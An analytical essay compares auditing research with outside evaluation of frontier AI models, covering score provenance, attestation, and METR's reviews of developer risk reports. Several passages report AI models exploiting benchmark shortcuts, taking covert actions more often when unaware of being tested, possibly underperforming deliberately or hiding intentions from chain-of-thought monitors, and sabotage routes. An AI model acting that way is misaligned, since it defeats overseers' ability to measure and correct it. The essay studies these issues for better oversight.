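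In its update on 2024, the PCAOB's staff warned that bias could lead auditors "to anchor on management's estimates" and give too much weight to confirming evidence. The staff's examples include a team that found evidence against its initial risk assessment but did not revise the assessment. Another team noticed that its revenue analysis included data unrelated to revenue but did not consider what that meant for its test.

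These examples resemble the experiments in which auditors saw evidence of a misstatement but did not follow it up. However, inspectors work from audit files and interviews, which can show that a team failed to test an assumption but rarely why. Seeing management's figure first could have caused the failure, but so could a tight deadline or poor training. The warning about anchoring is therefore the staff's interpretation, which the inspection results do not test.

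At the firms it inspects every year, the PCAOB chooses about three quarters of the audits it reviews because they seem risky and most of the rest at random, so inspected audits are not a representative sample. In 2024 it expected serious deficiencies in about 37% of the audits chosen for risk and 19% of those chosen at random. In 2023 the rates were almost equal, at 40% and 39%. The effect of selection can evidently change a good deal from year to year, so even a trend in the overall rate is hard to interpret.

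The large improvement in 2025 is disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's improvement would occur by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% instead of 8%. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. EY, one of the Big Four, attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working out the causes.

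Future figures may be even harder to compare. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits. Inspectors would then also depend on information from the firms they inspect.

An audit can have a deficiency even if the company's accounts are correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies restate only the errors that someone discovers. If Griffith and colleagues are right that inspections reward checking management's model piece by piece, an audit firm could lower its deficiency rate by doing more of this checking without questioning the estimate as a whole.

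### Anchoring on an office's other clients

*Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* finds signs that auditors in real audits anchor on the risk level of their office's other clients. After controlling for a client's actual risk, the study finds that auditors act more conservatively when the client looks risky compared with those other clients. Clients that look riskier by this comparison also pay higher fees and are more likely to change auditors the following year.

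Psychological bias is only one explanation. An office with limited staff might sensibly concentrate on its riskiest clients, wherever they rank nationally. The auditors may also know of risks the researchers could not measure. The higher rate of switching fits Eutsler and colleagues' experiments, in which people who felt more ill will toward an auditor were more likely to recommend replacing it. But some of these auditors may have resigned, or raised their fees until the client left.

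Evaluators compare frontier developers with one another, and there are only a few. If all of them monitored their models poorly, an evaluator could consider the best one safe because it looks good beside the rest. The result raises this concern, which experiments with a single case file could not reveal. A fixed standard, written before the assessment, would give the evaluator something else to compare each developer with.

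### Corrections that auditors propose and then waive

When auditors find an error, they usually propose an adjustment to the accounts. If the client refuses, the auditors can waive the adjustment and still approve the accounts, provided they consider the amount immaterial. Unlike inspection totals, records of these negotiations show what auditors do after they find an error.

In 1994 William Kinney and Roger Martin reviewed studies of adjustments in more than 1,500 audits. The adjustments overwhelmingly reduced reported profits and assets, which suggests that auditors were correcting optimistic figures and did not generally accept whatever clients gave them. This does not contradict the experiment by Pike and colleagues, because the records would not include errors that auditors missed after seeing the client's figure.

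Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors from one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manage earnings, that is, to push reported profits toward a target. The auditors described 515 attempts. They were more likely to have required an adjustment when the amount was material, and less likely when the client was large or when managers had structured a transaction to satisfy a precise rule, which gave the auditors less ground to object.

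Leniency toward large clients is consistent with the experiment by Das and colleagues, in which auditors who had more to lose if a client left were more willing to waive a correction. But the same amount also matters less in a large company's accounts, and large companies may employ accountants who argue their case better. The evidence of leniency comes from auditors recalling past audits, who could describe only the attempts they had noticed.

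Auditors of American listed companies must keep a list of uncorrected misstatements and show it to the audit committee, which can then see whether many small errors all favor the company. AI evaluators have no such duty, so when an evaluator drops a finding after hearing the developer's reply, readers usually cannot tell whether the developer was right, the evaluator ran out of time, or the developer applied pressure.

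### Familiarity and long relationships

Multinational brands hire auditors to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, or when the factory rather than the brand paid for the audit.

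Returning inspectors might have become too friendly with managers or assumed that a factory was still as they remembered it. But the factory might also have fixed its problems since the last visit, or the audit company might have sent inspectors back mainly where the first visit went well. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences, but unlike the Gujarat researchers, these researchers did not have a second team repeat the inspections. The result on payment is more convincing because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which the randomly assigned system included how auditors were paid.

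Short and colleagues measured the familiarity of individual inspectors, which is important for embedded evaluators. Many studies of financial auditing instead measure how long a company has employed the same audit firm, and these have mostly found more problems early in the relationship than late. Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality accounts when the firm had audited the company for two or three years, and no decline in quality after nine years or more. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years.

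New auditors may miss problems because they do not yet understand the company. Troubled companies may also change auditors more often, which would also link new auditors to more audit failures. Timothy Bell, Monika Causholli and Robert Knechel (2015) relied less on known failures by using a Big Four firm's internal quality reviews. First-year audits scored lower, and quality then improved. It fell again after very long relationships, but only among privately held clients.

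Results for individual partners are more mixed. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) found that Australian partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that the company might fail. In a large American sample, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term and little benefit from replacing the partner.

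Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) had unusually direct evidence from China, where they could see the adjustments auditors made. Adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. The rules fix the date of rotation, so a sudden change in the client's accounts is less likely to explain the pattern than it would be if the switch were voluntary. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague would soon look at the same accounts.

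An experiment suggests one way familiarity could weaken judgment. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright gave 63 audit seniors a client's valuation of an investment with no market price. The client supported its aggressive discount rate by comparing the investment with other companies, one of which was a poor match. Some seniors learned that the client's past estimates for different investments had been accurate, while others learned that those estimates had needed material corrections.

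Seniors who knew of the client's accurate record sensibly planned less scrutiny. But they also rated the client's comparisons as more reasonable and did not distinguish a weak comparison from a somewhat better one, as seniors who knew of past errors did. Ten audit partners had said beforehand that the client's record would not change their assessment of the comparisons. The good record therefore seems to have made seniors less discerning as well as less doubtful. An embedded evaluator who finds a developer's figures correct week after week could similarly become less critical of an argument that those figures do not support.

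Experience may also reduce skepticism. Payne and Ramsay (2005), in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, found that seniors were less skeptical than junior staff, and that auditors who started from a low assessment of fraud risk were less skeptical than those who had no assessment. However, they measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was, and experienced auditors may have learned that most clients are honest.

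Research on new auditors suggests that in the OpenAI pilots, which last six weeks or four months, an evaluator's unfamiliarity with the company may be a greater danger than excessive closeness to it. But embedded evaluators work at the company full time and may get to know its staff much faster than auditors who visit for part of each year.

### Examiners stationed inside banks

The closest precedent for that daily contact is the resident bank examiner. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed New York Fed staff and described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. Some interviewees thought that colleagues stationed at banks had come to identify with the banks.

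Like the fraud cases, Beim's review followed a failure, and the staff he interviewed already knew the outcome. The interviews are good evidence that staff saw closeness and deference as problems, but not that working inside a bank caused the deference. Superiors who discouraged conflict could have produced the same behavior in supervisors who worked off site, and banks with off-site supervisors also failed.

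Other research on bank supervision suggests that being close to the supervised bank also has benefits. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after regulators closed nearby field offices, the American banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own funds and became more likely to fail. A plausible explanation is that distant supervisors learned less about the banks' activities, although the closures were not random.

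Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule was fixed, differences between banks are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers attributed it mainly to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. The study compares two institutions, so it does not isolate the effect of personal contact.

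Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found no significant effect of a few minutes' conversation on private valuations. The factory records and Beim's interviews suggest that familiarity harms oversight, while the studies of field offices and new auditors suggest that it helps. Closeness could both give evaluators better information and make them less willing to use it against the company, and most of these studies measure only the combined effect.

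Regulators have tried to keep what examiners learn from working closely with a firm while limiting their attachment to it. In 2014, after a review by supervisors from other countries, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, planned to rotate examiners at large banks more formally and to expand the role of experts who compare banks with one another. An AI evaluator could similarly keep a few people in place long enough to learn the developer's systems, replace them at staggered dates, and have colleagues who have never worked there review the evidence. Developers' confidentiality terms would have to allow those colleagues to see it.

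## Tracing AI test results to their source

Auditing standards rank evidence partly by where it comes from, but AI evaluators have no agreed ranking of their own. They could build one by asking how far the developer was able to shape each piece of evidence before they saw it. Starting with the evidence that developers can shape most, it would run as follows:

1. The developer states a result. In December 2024, BusinessGhana reports, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that the company's o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Listeners could not tell what those settings were or whether customers would get them.
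2. The developer summarises its own test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers cannot tell how hard the questions are.
3. The developer hands over raw transcripts, such as the sample that METR received from Anthropic in 2025. Even if the sample is fair, the developer's prompts may not have brought out the worst behavior.
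4. The evaluator tests a model that the developer hosts, using the developer's setup. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The developer could supply a different version from the one it releases, see the test questions, or provide a setup that holds the model back.
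5. The evaluator uses its own setup on a model whose identity it has verified. This is easy when the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because evaluators can run their own copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a pilot that came close to it with a proprietary Google model. The evaluator may still get less out of the model than a determined user would.
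6. The evaluator gathers evidence with no developer involvement. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found 211 sources by outsiders on subjects such as bias and privacy. Such work usually starts after release, and outsiders cannot see how the company uses its models internally.

The ranking shows how much an evaluator has to trust the developer, but the quality of evidence also depends on other things. For example, an admission against the developer's interest is only a statement but can be strong evidence. Technical advice from the developer can also improve a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking tasks when its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, condensed earlier steps to preserve the important details. An evaluator who refused such advice might have missed this.

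*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each published score as first-party, third-party or collaborative, and flagging scores that only the developer has reported. These labels are useful but coarse. An outsider's tests through Codex and on downloaded weights could both count as third-party, although OpenAI would have far more influence over the Codex test.

### What system cards leave out

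Readers can judge where a result came from only if the developer explains how it ran the test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The cards, all from spring 2025, were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then resolved the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

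At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly, but no single test came near that total. One OpenAI test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

None of the cards gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods developers used to bring out the model's abilities. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation. The cards also included no example questions and didn't state concretely what evidence would have falsified their conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how several results together would change its verdict.

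The o3 card shows how much a test's format can affect its results. OpenAI used an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, and had the model pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both in a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since it had disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But anyone who relied on the card would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

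Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

Three cards from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Developers may also have good reasons to hide elicitation methods that could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the full details to an independent organisation, which would attest publicly that the testing followed good practice.

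Reports on models with downloadable weights can be sparse too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 of them. Its entries for two 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 and Solar Open, record no third-party evaluation and no stated number of test runs.

In a larger study, Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published at a model's release with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation that a reader could properly understand). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

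Part of that gap probably reflects how the researchers found their sources. A developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out, while outside studies entered the sample because they covered one of the subjects. The scores also measure detail, so a thorough description of a poor test could earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint assessments with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which cover other risks.

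Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows who labelled its training data or how much computing power it used. Just 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. One company representative said in an interview that firms leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. If that is typical, readers should follow Grossman and Milgrom's theory and treat missing environmental figures as bad news.

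### Cases in which outside results differed

Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested o3 on it after the model's release in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model scored about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had claimed the previous December. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, allowed more computing, or run a different set of problems. Epoch used 290 problems from a newer release of the test, while an earlier release had 180.

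ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version of o3 on a separate set of reasoning puzzles, said the public version was a different model and every released tier was smaller than the version it had tested. OpenAI's figure could therefore have been correct for a model that customers never received.

Epoch's check was less independent than it might appear. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout problems.

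Publishing only the best of several scores can mislead even when every score is genuine. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that one leading developer had tested 27 private variants on it and published the top scorer, as Trask and colleagues recount. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. Some variants probably were better than others, so luck would explain only part of the winner's lead. But even with a perfect record of the winning run, an evaluator could not detect the inflated score without knowing about the other 26 variants.

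Dataconomy reports that, in a similar case, Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version of a model than the one it released.

A developer may also revise its summary after publishing it. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model and found that the reported hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The previous model's rate also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so OpenAI may have changed how it measured both. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Evaluators who rely on a published figure should save a dated copy.

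Outside evaluators' results also need checking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successful runs. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

### Comparisons across many models

Striking mismatches attract attention, so they are a poor guide to how often developers' figures are wrong. Epoch AI checked more systematically, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It compared its own scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and found no significant differences. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

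Epoch's own scores had standard errors of two to three points, so its test could have missed a moderate exaggeration by any one developer. The eight results together are more reassuring, because the published scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a margin of error of about two points either way. One of the published scores, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed.

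Developers' and outside evaluators' scores sometimes differ even on this test. Anthropic claimed 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship program, is broader. From data on 447 models, it matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had run the same model on the same test. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly. The 5-point figure is tentative, however, because SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5. The project also used language models to match the scores, and its own audit found 27 methodological problems.

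LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* found a correlation of 0.79 between developers' reported coding results and outside evidence for 49 models. Developers' figures are therefore a fair guide to which models code better. But the correlation cannot show whether developers all exaggerate their scores, because it would stay the same if every developer added five points.

Honest testers can easily differ by five points. On a well-known coding test, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The service that hosts the model can also affect scores, since some services cut off long answers or return errors that count as failures. But if such differences were random, they would lower developers' scores about as often as they raised them. A consistent gap in the developers' favor suggests that they find better settings for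 their own models, publish their better results, or both.

Developers want high scores on all the tests in these comparisons. On a test of a dangerous ability, a developer may welcome a low score, and weak elicitation would produce one. The reassuring results on science and coding therefore cannot show that developers try equally hard when a high score could delay a release.

### Technical proof of where a result came from

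Some of these problems would be easier to detect if test records came with proof of their origin. Most methods rely on a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. In a signed log, the developer's system hashes each transcript, adds the hash of the previous entry, and signs the result with a secret key. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the latest hash can detect any later change or deletion. The log cannot prove that the entries were accurate to begin with, or that the developer has no second log of runs with worse results. Evaluators could detect a choice among 27 variants only if developers registered every run before it started.

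An attested test run also ties the result to a particular model and test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory and can sign a description of the software running in it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The auditor loads these into the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model. Neither can see the other's files.
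3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result.
4. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

When a customer later uses the model, another enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log. With this system, a customer could have seen that the o3 on sale was not the o3 that OpenAI had tested.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without graphics chips, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test instead of 58.9%.

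Newer chips make larger tests practical. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot in August, and Trask and colleagues later described it in detail. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI verification, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. Google could not read the prompts, so it could not train a later model on them, and AVERI could not copy the weights. "Double-blind" here refers to this secrecy. AVERI could still have known Google's own safety results before grading, so its judgment was not necessarily a blind estimate.

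An enclave protects both parties only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services verified the enclave's signed report. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement. Employees of Google and AVERI wrote the account of the pilot together, so it is also collaborative evidence.

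Without the provider's help, evaluators can also look for signs of a substituted model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several methods, including statistical tests of the answers and of the probabilities a model assigns to words. It considers providers that use a compressed model, substitute another model for a random share of requests, or try to evade the test.

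*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that counts answers the advertised model would be unlikely to give, after allowing for legitimate differences in how providers run it. The method met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the method could detect it after a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. But evaluators need a copy of the advertised model to score the answers on their own computer, and outsiders have no copy of a proprietary model.

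Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. They do not require trusting the chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues note that they are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Some companies already use enclaves to identify the model behind an answer. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

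| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider saved the hash | Whether the entries were accurate and whether other runs exist |
| Attested test run | A specific model, code and set of questions produced the result | Whether the hardware is trustworthy and whether customers get the same model |
| Substitution test | The answers are unlikely to come from the advertised model | Whether a service that passes has really supplied that model |
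| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a given hash produced the answer | Whether that is the model evaluators tested |

### Genuine runs of bad tests

None of these methods can show that a test measures what it should. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared scores with and without a known shortcut in five cases. The shortcuts raised scores by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, a scoring fault gave full marks to an empty submission. An enclave could attest to that perfect score, and every hash would match. The five cases cannot show how common such faults are, because the researchers had already found a shortcut in each.

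Even carefully written tests contain mistakes. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* reports that Epoch's own audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and that Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026. The two o3 scores came from earlier versions, so proving their origin would not have made either a reliable measure of mathematical ability.

A sound test can also be too short. The UK AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for simulated hacking from 10 million to 100 million tokens and found that performance improved by up to 59%. OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at the largest budget. A verified result from a smaller budget would show only what the model did under that limit, and a well-funded attacker might achieve more.

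Models that recognise tests create a harder problem, because even authentic transcripts can be a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Removing its reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

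Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, uses these results to argue for it. Still, the experiment shows why sending prompts and reading the model's replies may not be enough for an outside evaluator. Editing a proprietary model's reasoning or inspecting its internal computations requires the developer's cooperation, so evaluators may have to depend more on the developer to get a more informative test.

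Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. The second question is often hard to answer because, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, developers do not make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Verified test runs would be most useful if developers first named the results that would change their conclusions. None of the three system cards in the STREAM comparison listed such results.

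## What published assessments of frontier models reveal about reliance

In its published assessments, METR describes what it asked AI developers for, what it received and what it could not check. These accounts can serve as case reports on how far one evaluator relied on developers and whether its questions changed anything. They are less useful for explaining why METR reached a particular judgment. Unlike the anchoring experiments, which compared auditors who had seen the client's figure with auditors who had not, METR's assessments have no comparison group. In most of them, nobody yet knows for certain whether the developer's conclusion was right.

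### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In the risk report that METR reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 could set up a later catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic argued against all nine on the grounds that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

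METR had no way to observe many of the facts behind these claims, so it listed them in its assurance checklist for Anthropic to confirm and briefly explain. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- It had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its chain of thought.
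- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR had enough access to get about as much out of the model as Anthropic could.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew better a chance to object.

In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. This weakened Anthropic's claim that it would notice hidden motives, because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions could learn to keep them without writing them down. Anthropic revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped the company notice an internal miscommunication, which makes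 an honest mistake more likely than an attempt to mislead.

METR pursued five points, and one led to a correction. The correction is good evidence that METR's questions improved Anthropic's account, and that the checklist alone would have left METR with a false assumption. METR chose those five points because they seemed important, so one in five is a poor estimate of the share of the remaining answers that were wrong.

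METR also checked the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If the checklist contained a serious error and each knowledgeable employee had a 30% chance of revealing it, one interview would miss the error 70% of the time, and five independent interviews would miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

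METR relied more heavily on Anthropic for two other points. One was whether to test Anthropic's monitors on MALT, METR's own collection of recorded model behaviors. METR decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviors did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. The reason is sensible, but METR's decision not to test a safeguard still rested partly on advice from employees of the company that built it.

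The other point was effective compute, an estimate of how much computation went into a model, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic used the increase between models to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR received the estimates and later some details of how Anthropic had calculated them, but it could not directly verify them and had to trust Anthropic. These were the only redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment, so readers had to rely on METR's account of them.

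### Counting the issues that evaluators raise

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR cautions that the lists are not directly comparable, because some of the final issues are new and Anthropic dealt with some of the old ones in conversation or in writing without changing its report.

The fall could mean that Anthropic fixed its argument, that it supplied evidence that answered METR's doubts, or that METR dropped some objections after weeks of discussion with people who disagreed. Only the last would suggest anchoring, and even then Anthropic might have been right. METR's totals do not show how it resolved each issue, whereas auditors' lists of waived corrections show which errors a client left in its accounts.

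In 2025, OpenAI planned to let anyone download its gpt-oss models, so it first retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, in order to estimate what an attacker might achieve. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method from a draft paper, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, made up of 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the other 10. The reviewers evidently influenced the work on the points they considered most urgent, but the count doesn't establish whether OpenAI was right to reject the other recommendations or whether the reviewers missed a flaw in the method.

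In the Anthropic review, METR grades an issue as critical only if it would make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. A reviewer therefore has to form a view of the conclusion before grading problems with the argument, and one who already leans toward the conclusion may grade each gap as tolerable. Several significant issues could also be critical together even if none is critical alone.

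METR still had three significant concerns in its published review: that Opus 4 could have bad intentions without putting them into words, that it might behave well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had not explained how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be. The first two concern whether a misaligned model would have revealed itself.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. METR had measured those abilities itself, so its agreement looks reasonable. A model that fails at most long tasks would be bad at sabotage even if it attempted it. But METR knew Anthropic's conclusion throughout, and a single review cannot show whether METR would have reached the same one from the test results alone. METR also acknowledged when it published the review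 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and relied partly on evidence that did not come from the developer. It considered several of the report's supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

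Outside evidence mattered even more in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

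The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have produced the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

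Eleven employees chose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic then messaged the other five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of these conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But METR objected that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

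Following up only the alarming answers can distort a survey even without any pressure. Suppose 4 of the 16 employees think the model could replace a researcher and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong answer. Six employees would then give the alarming answer, three of them by mistake. If the company asks only those six to reconsider, the three mistakes are corrected and three alarming answers remain. The fourth employee who thinks the model could replace a researcher ticked "Unlikely" by mistake and is never asked to reconsider. Asking everyone would have produced the correct total of four. Kinney and Haynes described the same fault in auditors who look only for errors that would bring their estimate closer to the client's figure.

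One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had disclosed it in correspondence, where Anthropic also said that the employee "was clearly answering something different". An evaluator who had seen only the published summary would have had no reason to suspect that an answer was missing.

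METR also noticed that Anthropic's survey might have anchored the employees who took it. Employees read at the start that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own reviewers may also have been anchored, since they had already read the conclusion they were judging.

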